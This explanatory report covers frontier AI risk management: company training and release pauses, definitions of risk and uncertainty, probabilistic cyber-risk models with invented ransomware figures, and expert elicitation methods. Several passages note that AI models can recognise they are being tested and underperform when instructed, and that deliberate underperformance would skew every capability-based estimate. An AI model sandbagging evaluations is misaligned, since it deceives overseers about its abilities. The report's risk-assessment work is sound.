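# Managing the risks of advanced AI under uncertainty: models, scenarios and human judgement

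## The decisions to be made and the kinds of uncertainty they face

AI risk management means working out what harm an AI system could cause, judging how likely and how serious that harm would be, and deciding what to do about it. For narrow software, such as a program that reads X-rays, this is much like managing the risks of any other product. It is harder for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems, in which one underlying model writes software, answers medical questions and helps plan experiments. The people in charge have to act even though, as *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) points out, most existing AI standards predate such systems and scientists have reached no stable consensus on how to assess them.

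### Who decides what

The earliest decision, made before a model exists, is whether to begin pretraining, the long and expensive stage in which a network learns from a very large body of data. Ortutay (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that in November 2026 Anthropic, the US company behind the Claude models, postponed the start of this stage from November to January. The delay of at least six weeks was meant to give the company time to tighten security and improve alignment (roughly, the fit between a system's behaviour and what people intend). No incident prompted the delay, and chief executive Dario Amodei said the company would wait longer if it had not made enough progress by January. The delay weakens Anthropic's position in a close race. Amodei estimates that US developers are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely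 more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models.

A company can also pause training that is already under way. OpenAI did so in August 2026, during reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model attempts tasks and learns to favour whatever scores well. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives two reasons: an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might have reached the company's "Critical" level of cyberattack ability. Constellation Research's *OpenAI*, an article on the slowdown, quotes the company as saying that it halted this training for two weeks on models it meant to deploy, and that its largest planned run was still on hold.

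The next decision is whether to use the model inside the company. A developer can use a new model in its own research long before selling it, and this step is easy to overlook because no customer sees it. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic will now wait 14 days before it applies any model that "advances the frontier" to research on making later models more capable. Amodei presents the wait as a small first step towards a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which models build better models without human guidance.

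The decision the public notices is whether to release a model. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI had delayed Astra while it expanded testing and security. Anthropic has gone further by pausing the general release of new advanced models, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

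Governments can restrict a model that is already in use. On June 12, 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, inside or outside the country, from its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. To be sure of complying, the company cut off every customer's access to the models, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Washington lifted the restrictions about three weeks later, the broadcaster DW reported. Washington had also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners.

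An industry-wide pause differs from one company's delay because no single company can impose it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping AI development infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states must not develop advanced AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes safe AI is possible. He wants legislators to adopt narrower rules that block the training or deployment of models past certain levels of ability unless safety has improved to match.

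Several groups within a company share the decision. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects its recommendations, and a board committee oversees the result. Regulators are less directly involved. Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet Californian and European law, OpenAI itself determines whether the remaining risk is acceptable and records its reasons. The framework describes deciding whether a model has crossed a danger threshold as partly "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence".

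### Risk, hazard and harm

In 1981 the engineers Stanley Kaplan and John Garrick broke risk down into three questions. What can go wrong? How likely is it? If it does go wrong, what are the consequences? Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, take this triplet as a foundation for work on AI. A full answer is a list, and in symbols the risk *R* is the whole list:

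R = {(s₁, p₁, x₁), (s₂, p₂, x₂), …}

where each *s* is a scenario, *p* its likelihood and *x* the damage it does. It is tempting to multiply each likelihood by its damage, add up the products and call the total the risk. Paté-Cornell (2025), in *Quantitative Risk Analysis*, considers that total insufficient, since it hides the extremes. A one-in-ten chance of ten deaths and a one-in-a-million chance of a million deaths both come to one expected death, and few governments would treat them alike.

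ISO 31000, the general international standard for risk management, defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, including good effects. ISO/IEC Guide 51, the basis for many product-safety standards, instead defines risk in terms of the probability and severity of harm. Ziosi and colleagues give priority to the second definition for frontier AI, and the six-week delay shows why the choice matters. If the delay works as Anthropic intends, it lowers the risk of harm to the public, but it may well raise the risk to Anthropic's commercial objectives. Someone who uses the same word for both can trade one off against the other without noticing.

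A hazard is a source of possible harm, such as ice on a pavement, and a harm is the damage itself, such as a broken hip. The top cyber tier in OpenAI's framework describes a hazard, a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. It leads to harm only if someone gains access to the model and wants to misuse it (or the model acts on its own), the safeguards fail, and the defenders of a hospital or power grid, for example, are too slow. Touzet and colleagues complain that published attempts to estimate AI risk mostly stop at measuring capabilities. A capability score is one input to a risk estimate, but it leaves out who would attack, what they would attack and how the damage would come about.

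### Chance, ignorance and dispute

Paté-Cornell explains the two basic kinds of uncertainty with a die. If the die is balanced, each face has a probability of 1/6 and nobody can tell which will come up. This chance variation is called aleatory uncertainty. If the die might be loaded and nobody has checked, the probabilities themselves are unknown. This lack of knowledge is called epistemic uncertainty. A few thousand throws would remove most of the epistemic uncertainty but none of the aleatory uncertainty.

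Someone who knows that a die is fair and someone who has no idea how it is loaded both give a six a 1/6 chance on a single throw. For ten sixes in a row, the first person puts the chance at 1/6¹⁰, about one in 60 million. The second, who considers every possible loading equally likely, puts it at one in 3,003, because each six is evidence that the die favours sixes. Uncertainty about the odds therefore makes a long run of bad results far more probable than chance alone would.

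Suppose that a model's safety filter lets through 1% of dangerous requests. Out of 1,000 such requests, about ten will succeed, usually between four and sixteen, with the variation due to chance. But the 1% was measured on requests that testers thought of. Attackers will think of others, and repeating the old tests won't show how often those succeed. Every copy of the model also shares the same weaknesses, so the failures may not be independent. Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, raise the same concern about the many products that companies build on one general-purpose model.

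The economist Frank Knight drew a related distinction in 1921, and his terms still cause confusion. He used "risk" to mean uncertainty with measurable odds. A champagne maker cannot tell which bottles will burst, but knows roughly what share will and can enter the loss as a cost. Knight used "uncertainty" for cases where no such measurement is possible, like the prospects of a wholly new business. In safety engineering, however, risk is Kaplan and Garrick's list whether or not anyone can measure the odds. Some also reject the idea that Knight's distinction limits the use of probability. Paté-Cornell holds that Bayesian probability, which expresses a degree of belief given all the available information, covers both chance and ignorance. One can always write down a probability, but the example of the die is a reason for some care in deciding how much weight to give one that rests mostly on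 ignorance.

Deep uncertainty is a still wider state, in which the parties to a decision do not know, or cannot agree on, the right model of the situation, the probabilities, or the value of the possible outcomes. Decisions about advanced AI arguably face all three problems. Amodei argues that the size of the risk depends on what builders and governments do, and so rejects the picture of AI development as "rolling a set of grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. He seems right about this, which means that nobody can put a single figure on a model's danger without specifying who will have access to it and behind which safeguards. His further claim, that the right choices can make the risks very small, is disputed, and he heads a company with a large stake in its being true. The parties also value outcomes differently. A person who fears a Chinese lead more than an accident will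 reject a long pause even after agreeing on every probability.

### Why lack of knowledge dominates

Modern AI models have no equivalent of the drawings an engineer can use to judge whether a bridge will stand. Developers choose an architecture, the data and the computing power, and an automatic procedure then adjusts billions of internal numbers until the outputs improve. Touzet and colleagues conclude that developers lack a complete blueprint of the system's internal logic, and that interpretability, the field that tries to recover this logic after training, has so far given only limited help. Even the most reliable patterns developers have found in training give a risk manager too little information. Kolt and colleagues explain that the average error in training falls predictably as models grow, but the particular abilities that come with a lower error do not appear predictably. Their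 example is FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems that the mathematician Terence Tao expected to remain too hard for AI for at least several years. OpenAI's o3 model solved over 25% of them, while earlier models had solved 2%.

Insurers can price house fires because houses burn down every day, but there is no such record for catastrophes caused by AI. Other industries that lacked a record of their own have used experience from elsewhere. Paté-Cornell recalls that the designers of the first nuclear power plants drew on the US Navy's experience with submarine reactors. AI developers can draw on their own older models, though these may have lacked exactly the abilities that matter most. Near misses also help if people heed them. Several preceded the 2010 blowout of BP's well in the Gulf of Mexico, and the crew hoped for the best. OpenAI did act on the Hugging Face incident, which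 was also a near miss, but one event shows that something can happen and gives little idea of how often.

Paté-Cornell observes that test data are worth more the closer the test comes to real conditions, and gives the example of the shaking table, on which engineers subject a model building to an artificial earthquake. The table has to reproduce the right waves. Nobody knows the equivalent conditions for AI, since users will combine a model with tools, instructions and other models in ways that no tester has tried. OpenAI therefore treats a one-time measurement of a model's abilities as a lower bound, and has sometimes treated a model as past a threshold because it could not rule this out. An AI model may also perform differently because it is being tested, which a building cannot do. Even the lowest of OpenAI's tiers for loss of control includes models that can, if prompted, recognise that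 they are in a test, and underperform when instructed to.

We can reduce uncertainty about AI that comes from lack of knowledge, unlike uncertainty that comes from chance, and this is much of the case for careful analysis. But knowledge of one model becomes partly outdated when the next arrives. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* acknowledges that safety arguments for AI are hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings its own complexity.

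### Models, scenarios, forecasts and simulations

People who analyse such decisions distinguish between four words that are used interchangeably in everyday speech. The table applies each word to one danger, the theft of a model's weights. Weights are the learned numbers that let anyone who has them run the model. The figures in the table are invented.

| Term | What it is | Question it answers | Example |
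|---|---|---|---|
| Model | A simplified representation of a system and how it changes | What depends on what? | The chance of theft rises with the number of capable attackers and falls as security improves |
| Scenario | A coherent account of how events could unfold | What could happen, and by what steps? | A contractor sells a password, a foreign agency copies the weights, and a version without safeguards spreads |
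| Forecast | A probability or value for a defined event or quantity at a set time | How likely is it, or how much? | A 4% chance of theft by the end of June 2027 |
| Simulation | A run of a model, or of people playing roles, from stated assumptions | What follows if the assumptions hold? | 10,000 runs with training from November and 10,000 with training from January |

In this report, "model" can mean either an AI model or a risk model, such as one that describes the theft of an AI model. A scenario can be part of a risk model. Touzet and colleagues build theirs from scenarios, adding a likelihood and a severity to each step. A scenario can also be used alone, without probabilities, to make people think through what they would do.

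The most harmful confusion is probably to read a simulation as a forecast. If the analyst has misjudged how many capable attackers there are, all 20,000 runs in the example share the mistake, and running 20,000 more will not expose it. A forecast can at least be checked, because by July 2027 the theft will have happened or not, provided that someone would detect it. But forecasts in this field can also change the outcomes they predict, a problem Kolt and colleagues describe as "performative prediction". If a forecast of theft frightens a company into improving its security, it may prevent the theft, and the forecast will then look wrong.

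### The order of work

According to Ziosi and colleagues, standards divide risk management into planning, identification, analysis, evaluation and mitigation. A decision about advanced AI follows roughly the same course. Analysts first lay out the steps from hazard to harm, often as fault trees and event trees, and then get probabilities for those steps from experts and forecasters. They can then use the model to simulate a choice such as a delay, but they should test whether the model is trustworthy before anyone relies on it. Scenarios and rehearsals add what the model leaves out. Decision-makers then have to choose an action while the probabilities are still in dispute, and decide whether to wait for evidence that may never be complete. The standards put thresholds and safety arguments at the very start, since a limit that a company sets after seeing the results restrains nobody, but one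 needs some knowledge of the other methods to see what a limit can sensibly refer to. Paté-Cornell asks that the decision-maker's preferences enter only after the analysis is done. Even if analysts manage that, people still have to decide how much risk is too much.

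## Building a model that runs from hazard to harm

AI developers can borrow a method from nuclear engineering, called probabilistic risk assessment, to get from a capability score to an estimate of harm. In the 1970s, nuclear engineers knew roughly how often pumps and valves failed, but large reactor accidents were too rare for anyone to estimate their probability by counting them. For the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission therefore broke a catastrophe into smaller events, estimated the probability of each and combined the results. Critics attacked the figures, but the study drew attention to small leaks and operators' mistakes at a time when regulators worried mostly about the rupture of a large pipe. The Three Mile Island accident of 1979 involved both a small leak and operators' mistakes. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues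 (2026) name the 1975 study as a particular inspiration for work on AI.

The fullest attempt to apply the method to AI comes from the research organisation SaferAI. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) sets out six steps: choose scenarios, split them into factors, estimate the risk without AI, pick measurable indicators of what AI can do, estimate how much AI adds (the uplift), and combine everything by simulation. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) then applies these steps to cyberattacks, which are a good test case because criminals already use AI for them and most of the harm is financial.

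### Choosing scenarios and splitting them into factors

Nobody can model every possible cyberattack, so Murray and colleagues classify attacks by who carries them out, whom they hit and how they proceed. For attackers, they use a scale from the think tank RAND that runs from amateur hackers to the top-priority operations of the most capable states. Combining all the categories gives 560 kinds of attack. They then drop the unrealistic ones, such as an amateur taking on a well-guarded defence target, along with near-duplicates and attacks that AI would barely affect.

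The team narrowed the list to nine scenarios with the help of four cybersecurity experts. One covers phishing by amateurs, and two cover somewhat more skilled criminals who buy or steal logins. Another covers attacks that flood a service with traffic to knock it offline. Two cover ransomware (software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays), against small companies and against large ones. Two cover sabotage of small and large infrastructure, and the last covers espionage by a leading state.

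When choosing attacks, the analysts favoured those that have been common in the past. This leaves out wholly new attacks, such as an AI agent spreading a worm through self-driving cars. Murray and colleagues thought this acceptable for a 12-month horizon, because new kinds of attack would probably make up a small part of the total. They wrote in December 2025, so that period has ended.

Each scenario then gets the same formula:

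yearly loss = attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance of success × damage per success

Ransomware against small companies can serve as an example, with invented figures. Without AI, 200 gangs each make five attempts per year, 4% of attempts succeed, and each success does $2 million of damage. With AI, all four figures rise a little.

| Factor | Without AI | With AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
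| Attackers | 200 | 300 | 1.5 |
| Attempts per attacker per year | 5 | 8 | 1.6 |
| Chance of success | 4% | 6% | 1.5 |
| Damage per success | $2 million | $3 million | 1.5 |
| Expected yearly loss | $80 million | $432 million | 5.4 |

The loss rises 5.4 times although no factor rises more than 1.6 times. Someone who looked only at the success rate would see a rise of two percentage points and might well think it minor. Splitting the loss into factors also separates the effect of better attacks from the effect of more attacks. Each attempt is 1.5 times as likely to succeed, and there are 2.4 times as many attempts.

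### Drawing the steps of an attack

The chance of success needs to be broken down further than the other factors, because an attack is a sequence of steps and AI may help with only some of them. Engineers can map such a sequence forwards or backwards. An event tree maps it forwards, starting from a triggering event and branching wherever something can go right or wrong. For the ransomware gang, the tree would start with the choice of a victim and branch on whether the gang gets into the network, whether it gains administrator privileges, whether it spreads to other machines and whether it locks the files.

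A fault tree starts from the disaster, here the locked files, and works backward to whatever had to happen first. Logical gates join the causes. At an AND gate every cause is necessary, so the analyst multiplies the probabilities, taking each on the assumption that the earlier steps succeeded. At an OR gate one cause is enough. Suppose that the gang can get in by tricking an employee, which works 37.5% of the time, or by exploiting a flaw in the company's website, which works 20% of the time. If the two are independent, the chance that at least one works is

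1 − (1 − 0.375) × (1 − 0.2) = 0.5

If a failed attempt would alert the company, the gang can try only one route, so the analyst uses a "choice" gate and counts only the route taken. If the gang can try both, it gets in 50% of the time. When the other three steps succeed 40%, 40% and 50% of the time, the whole attack succeeds 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 4% of the time, as in the table. Now suppose AI writes more convincing emails, so that the trick works half the time, and also raises the chance of gaining administrator powers from 40% to 50%. The gang then gets in 60% of the time, and the whole attack succeeds 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 6% of the time.

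For real attacks, Murray and colleagues take the steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue that sorts attackers' methods under 14 aims, from reconnaissance to final impact. They include a step only if failing at it would stop the attack. Analysts must judge how finely to divide the steps. Narrow steps are easier for experts to estimate and easier to match with tests of AI ability. But when experts estimate a broad step, they also allow, perhaps without noticing, for routes that the analyst left out. And if several experts estimate narrow steps while each pictures a different attack, the product of their estimates may not describe any attack that could happen. Murray and colleagues keep the steps broad for state attackers, whose methods are mostly unknown.

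A diagram of this kind is useful even without numbers. It can show that two abilities, each harmless enough alone, make a complete attack possible when one AI model has both. It can also reveal a bottleneck, a step that attackers cannot skip and defenders could focus on. And it shows where tests are missing. The SaferAI team, for example, needed a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) for social engineering, or tricking people, and found none that met its criteria. Jackson and Raman add in their workshop paper that drawing the steps forces people to write down assumptions they would otherwise leave unstated. The diagram doesn't settle whether to release a model, but it helps people who disagree about a release be more specific about where they disagree.

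### The world without AI, and the difference AI makes

Analysts need to estimate losses without AI before they can say what it adds. Murray and colleagues built their baseline from police and government reports, security companies' figures and case studies, mostly from the two or three years before attackers widely adopted AI. The records are poor because criminals do not publish their failures and victims often keep quiet to protect their reputations. The baseline will also get harder to observe as fewer attackers work without AI.

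An expert reviewed every baseline. To test whether such a review catches errors, the team falsified three of 12 probabilities, along with the reasons for them, and sent all 12 to one reviewer. The reviewer objected to all three. This is encouraging, but the test involved only one reviewer, and planted errors may be easier to spot than genuine ones.

The analysts next chose measurable indicators of how many new ransomware gangs an AI model will lead to, since nobody can measure that number directly. Trials that compare people working with and without AI would be more informative than benchmarks, but they are expensive, and each covers a single AI model that will soon be out of date. The analysts therefore reviewed about two dozen cybersecurity benchmarks and kept two. They rejected most of the others for using multiple-choice questions or relying on another AI model to grade the answers.

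Cybench contains 40 puzzles from hacking contests, and the fastest human team's time on each is a rough measure of its difficulty. In BountyBench, the AI model has to find, exploit or repair 40 real software flaws for which companies had paid rewards.

Experts then link the benchmarks to the factors. They estimate the value each factor would take if attackers had full use of an AI model and a given task were the hardest that the model could reliably do. Repeating this for about five tasks of rising difficulty gives a curve with one point per task. Analysts can then use the curve to turn a new AI model's test score into a new estimate of risk without consulting the experts again.

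Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. For every value, each expert gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible figures, and their confidence that the truth lay between those two. The experts first worked alone, then debated the results in an online workshop chaired by skilled forecasters, and afterwards made a second set of estimates alone. Filling in one of the nine risk models, ransomware against small companies, required 50 estimates from each expert over a period of weeks, one for each combination of ten factors and five tasks.

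The team lacked the resources to do this nine times, so it used simulated experts for the other eight scenarios. It prompted a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to answer as each of five cybersecurity specialists with different backgrounds, and a human expert checked the answers for implausible values. The team also ran the simulated experts on the ransomware scenario to compare them with the human experts.

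### Combining the estimates

To track how the parts of the model depend on each other, Murray and colleagues use a Bayesian network, a diagram of boxes and arrows in which the probabilities in each box depend on the boxes that point to it. In the cyber study, arrows run from the benchmark scores at the top to the factors below, so a better score changes the probabilities for several steps of the attack at once. A plain tree is poorly suited to representing shared causes like this.

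Analysts can also use a Bayesian network to reason from effects back to causes. Suppose there is an even chance that a gang has the AI tool from the invented example, which raises the success rate of attempts from 4% to 6%. If one of the gang's attempts succeeds, the chance that it had the tool rises to 0.06 / (0.06 + 0.04), or 60%. Analysts can revise their estimates this way as incidents come in. The networks in the cyber study are simpler, because the team built them mainly to estimate the overall chance that an attack succeeds. They also leave out some links that must exist, such as easy profits attracting new attackers.

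That leaves the experts' ranges. It is tempting to multiply the best guesses together and ignore the rest, but this can go badly wrong when the range is lopsided. Suppose an expert's best guess for the damage per success is $2 million, with $1 million and $15 million as the extremes. For quantities with no natural ceiling, Murray and colleagues use a curve called the PERT distribution, whose mean is

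(lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6

This comes to $4 million. The expected yearly loss without AI is then $160 million instead of $80 million, although the expert's best guess is still the same. (In the study the analysts fit the two ends of the curve to the expert's stated range and confidence.)

There is no such shortcut with four or more uncertain factors, so analysts use Monte Carlo simulation. A computer picks one of the experts at random, draws a value for every factor from that expert's ranges, and calculates and records the yearly loss. Each draw uses only one expert's ranges because someone who expects many attackers may also expect heavy damage. The computer repeats this process until the recorded losses form a distribution, which the analyst can use to find, for example, a 90% chance that the expected loss exceeds $1 billion.

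This spread covers only the experts' uncertainty about the average loss. It leaves out random variation from year to year, so a single year could be far worse than the top of the range. Murray and colleagues accept that their method probably understates risks in which rare disasters cause most of the damage, and they recommend modelling those separately.

### Results of the cyber study

In the study, "state of the art" refers to AI capabilities in October 2025, when the best systems solved 55% of the tasks on Cybench and 12.5% on BountyBench. The team also estimated the losses for an AI model that could do every task in both benchmarks. Now that OpenAI's Astra may have reached the company's "Critical" level, the estimate for the more capable model is probably the better guide.

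In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI of October 2025 raised the expected loss above the baseline. The expected loss from phishing by amateurs rose the most, and the explanations that came with the simulated estimates include personalised emails and research on victims. This result is hard to rely on because the benchmarks fit phishing worst, and neither tests whether an AI model can deceive anyone. The more capable AI raised the expected losses further. According to the explanations for attacks on large infrastructure, sophisticated exploits were a bottleneck that the AI of 2025 could not meaningfully help with, but a model that had mastered the benchmarks probably could.

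The expected loss fell in the two remaining scenarios, espionage by states and ransomware against large companies. Murray and colleagues suggest that AI tools of that time could mislead skilled attackers and slow them down, which is believable. But they also attribute the fall to a flaw in the simulated estimates. The baseline ranges had long tails, and the language model often replaced them with narrower, more even ones. This lowers the mean even if the best guess stays the same, just as the $15 million extreme raised it in the example above. The count of seven scenarios out of nine is therefore less reliable than it looks, and the two exceptions are weak evidence that AI reduces risk.

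The team also measured how much each factor was responsible, using Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among its contributors. Because the factors multiply, each one's share depends on the logarithm of its own increase. In the invented example, attempts per attacker would get 28% of the credit and the other three factors 24% each. No factor consistently ranked first across the nine scenarios, and attempts per attacker never did. AI also did not consistently favour weak attackers or strong ones. Getting in and running malicious code were among the five attack steps that mattered most, though these results also varied a lot. The team found no clear sign that AI would let criminals move up to larger and better-defended victims with ransomware, and the results for infrastructure were mixed.

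In the ransomware scenario that both groups estimated, the simulated and human experts' probability estimates differed by 6% on average and never by more than 15%. For quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage, the simulated experts' estimates were up to 70% lower. Multiplying the estimates together compounds these gaps, so the human experts' estimate of the increase in total loss was in some cases more than ten times the simulated one.

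If the human experts were nearer the truth, the other eight models understate the danger. They also misstate its sources, because the simulated estimates are too low for the effect of more frequent and costlier attacks but about right for the effect of better attacks. The simulated estimates sometimes fell as the tasks got harder, which makes no sense, since the prompt specified that the AI model could do all the easier tasks too.

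The human experts' estimates also had flaws. One expert gave a value three times lower than the baseline and seems to have overlooked the baseline, and another gave the same answer for every level of difficulty. An expert whose estimate is far from everyone else's has reason to give a wide range. Murray and colleagues tested whether experts did this by correlating the width of each range with its distance from the group's average. The correlation for individual experts ranged from 0.08 to 0.8, with a mean of 0.38, so some barely adjusted for being outliers.

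Uncertainty grew with AI ability in almost every scenario. With the human estimates, more than three quarters of the draws fell below the mean because a minority of very high draws pulled it up. Giving a decision-maker only the mean would hide this skew, while giving only the typical result would leave out most of the expected loss. No single factor accounted for the spread, so better data on one factor, such as the number of gangs, would not narrow it much.

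The study makes other simplifications. It overestimates losses by assuming that all attackers have unrestricted use of the AI and that defenders do nothing new, but underestimates them by leaving out new kinds of attack. For a company deciding on a release, the assumption about access matters most, and it is easy to relax. In the invented example, AI adds $352 million a year to losses. If safeguards kept the AI from 70% of the attackers who wanted it, and those attackers carried on as before, AI would add about $106 million instead. A company could compare these figures with the cost of the safeguards or of a delay.

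Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions for now. They think the results can already support "relative and directional analysis", such as working out which defences to fund first. Even that needs some care, because the simulated estimates distort the balance between factors. The strongest reason to publish the numbers is that other experts can dispute a particular value, which they could not do with a statement that AI "significantly" increases the risk.

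### Bands and threshold networks

Some analysts doubt that exact probabilities make sense for events without precedent. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) has assessors choose a likelihood band instead. Most of these bands span a factor of ten, and the highest runs from one in ten to certainty. The six severity bands begin at 1, 20, 700, 40,000, 3.5 million and 500 million deaths, with rough equivalents in money, jobs and environmental damage. A table converts each pair of likelihood and severity bands into a risk level from 0 to 9. For example, an outcome that would kill between 40,000 and 3.5 million people, with a likelihood between one in 1,000 and one in 100, gets a 6.

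Assessors can fill in such a table when they know very little, but it loses a lot of detail. The invented ransomware loss would move up one severity band, from the one starting at $10 million to the one starting at $200 million, but a loss that grew by the same factor of 5.4, from $250 million to $1.35 billion, would stay in the same band. The levels are also uneven. Multiplying the lower ends of the bands gives anywhere from 70 to 5,000 expected deaths within level 7.

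Wisakanto and colleagues aim for breadth, preferring "a mediocre answer to the right question" to an excellent answer to the wrong one. Their assessors work through a long list of an AI system's abilities, its knowledge, the tools and access it has, and the parts of society it could damage. For each item, they ask what could go wrong if it were as strong as it could plausibly become. They consider harm from dangerous abilities as well as from poor performance on important tasks. They also trace each path from ability to harm and from harm back to ability.

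For a single path, the calculation is much like the one for a ransomware attack:

P(harm) = P(ability exists) × P(misuse, if it exists) × P(harm, if misused)

After discussion, the assessors adopt the highest remaining estimate, and the worst scenario sets the overall risk level. This prevents averaging from hiding a possible disaster, but it lets one pessimistic assessor determine the overall level. The method's software was still an early test version when the paper appeared, so there is little evidence yet on how consistently different teams would score the same system.

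*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) takes a different approach, starting with the decision of whether to respond. It uses a Bayesian network to estimate whether a threat has crossed a threshold that should trigger a response such as a pause or an audit, with phishing as the case study. Unlike the SaferAI models, the network has separate nodes for defences, so the result can reflect the balance between attackers and defenders.

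A Bayesian network cannot directly show attackers and defenders adapting to each other over time, because its arrows may not form a loop. The number of probabilities it needs also grows quickly. A yes-or-no box with ten yes-or-no boxes pointing to it needs 1,024 probabilities, one for every combination, and there is no data for most of them.

The September 2026 workshop paper draws on a meeting of 22 experts to compare this network with the SaferAI method. The participants leaned towards keeping several models, because a model that shows clearly whether a threshold has been crossed may be poor at showing which safeguard would help most. If two models produce very different loss estimates but rank the safeguards in the same order, a decision-maker can still act on the ranking.

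Jackson and colleagues also warn that a model built from a few scenarios may give a lower bound on the risk. If the figure really is a lower bound and already exceeds what a company or regulator will tolerate, the case for holding back is strong, but a low figure does not prove safety. The cyber study's figures may not be a lower bound, because its assumptions about access and defence push them up.

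### Biological and loss-of-control risks

Most of this work has focused on cyberattacks. Murray and colleagues believe their six steps would also work for biological weapons, large-scale manipulation and loss of control, but they have tested them in depth only on cyberattacks. The workshop paper discusses open questions about several of these risks but doesn't fully model any of them. One obstacle is the lack of a shared list of steps. MITRE ATT&CK gives cybersecurity analysts a common vocabulary, but according to Jackson and colleagues, the other three risks have no equivalent.

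Modelling of biological risks has got a little further. Murray and colleagues point to 2025 work by Luca Righetti, which started from a hypothetical trial in which AI raised by ten percentage points the share of science undergraduates who could synthesise a virus as complex as influenza. Righetti then estimated how much this would increase the chance of a lone terrorist starting an epidemic. Righetti and John Halstead did similar work on AI-enabled computer worms. The recent lack of biological attacks also helps a little, because it limits how high the baseline risk can plausibly be.

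The formula for yearly loss still applies, but Paté-Cornell's objection to a single expected figure matters more here. Suppose, again with invented figures, that ten people each try to cause an epidemic once every ten years, one attempt in 1,000 succeeds, and each success kills a million people. The expected loss is 1,000 deaths a year, but almost all years would have no deaths and about one in 1,000 would have a million. The probability of exceeding a given number of deaths is therefore more useful to a government than the expected loss.

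Loss of control fits the method least well. The danger does not exist without AI, so there is no baseline without AI, and there are no past cases from which to list the steps. The number of attackers also has no obvious substitute. One could count the running copies of an AI model and the occasions on which each could do serious harm, but the chance per occasion would be close to guesswork, and copies of the same model would tend to fail together. The indicators are also less trustworthy, because if an AI model deliberately underperforms in tests, every estimate that depends on its scores will be too low at once. Murray and colleagues expect that, in a risk model that included this possibility, its probability would outweigh every other input.

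## Getting probabilities from experts and forecasters

A risk model needs a probability at every step, and many steps have no data from which to estimate one. In *Uncertainty Quantification with Experts*, Hanea, Hemming and Nane (2022) write that people usually turn to experts because data are absent or uninformative and someone must still make a critical decision. If an analyst simply asks a few experts, their answers tend to be overconfident, to cluster around the first figure mentioned, and to follow the most senior person in the group. Expert elicitation is a set procedure for reducing these faults.

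### Asking for a number

The analyst has to define the event before anything else. Two people who give 1% and 30% for "an AI catastrophe by 2030" may not disagree at all, if one is thinking of extinction and the other of a week without electricity. A usable question fixes the harm, the deadline and the conditions, for example "Will anyone outside the company obtain this model's full weights by 30 June 2027, if the company keeps its present security?" It helps to ask whether a stranger could settle the question afterwards from public records. (An undetected theft would fail this test.)

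The expert should then give a range before a best guess. People who name a best guess first tend to stay close to it, so their ranges are too narrow. *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol* uses a four-step question in which the expert gives the lowest value, the highest value, a best guess and then their confidence in the range.

Hemming's *The IDEA Protocol and performance weighting for expert elicitation* describes the steps of IDEA, which stands for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate". The organisers recruit a diverse group. Each expert studies the problem alone and submits a private, anonymous estimate. The organisers combine the estimates and show the experts how theirs compare, and a facilitator leads a discussion. Then everyone estimates again, still anonymously, and the organisers combine the second set. The experts don't have to agree.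 The discussion is meant to reveal that two people read the question differently, or that one knows a fact the others lack, and anonymity lets people change their minds without backing down in public. The experts in SaferAI's cyber study went through similar rounds. Under the Sheffield framework, another common protocol, the group instead tries to agree on one distribution.

Analysts need to convert experts' ranges to the same confidence level before comparing them. For example, an expert might expect 100 to 300 new ransomware gangs, with a best guess of 200, and be 70% sure of the range. To turn this into a 90% range, the analyst multiplies the distance from the best guess to each end by 90/70, which gives about 71 to 329. The rule is crude, but without it an expert could look precise just by giving a narrow range with low confidence.

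In *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018) tested the protocol on 14 future events on the Great Barrier Reef. They randomly divided 76 participants into eight groups and compared their answers with what happened. A group's pooled estimate was almost always more accurate than its members' individual estimates, and discussion improved both. This is good evidence for the protocol, but the reef is easier to forecast than a new AI model because scientists have monitored it for decades.

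The risk analyst Roger Cooke developed a method that gives more weight to experts who do well on test questions. The organisers pick perhaps 20 quantities from the field whose true values they know and the experts do not. For each quantity, the expert gives a low, a middle and a high figure, which the true value should have a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. If the expert is well calibrated, about one of the 20 true values should fall below the low figure, nine in each of the two middle intervals, and one above the high figure. The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would, by chance, deviate from this pattern at least as much as the expert did. A second score rewards narrow ranges, and the expert's weight is the product of the two scores.

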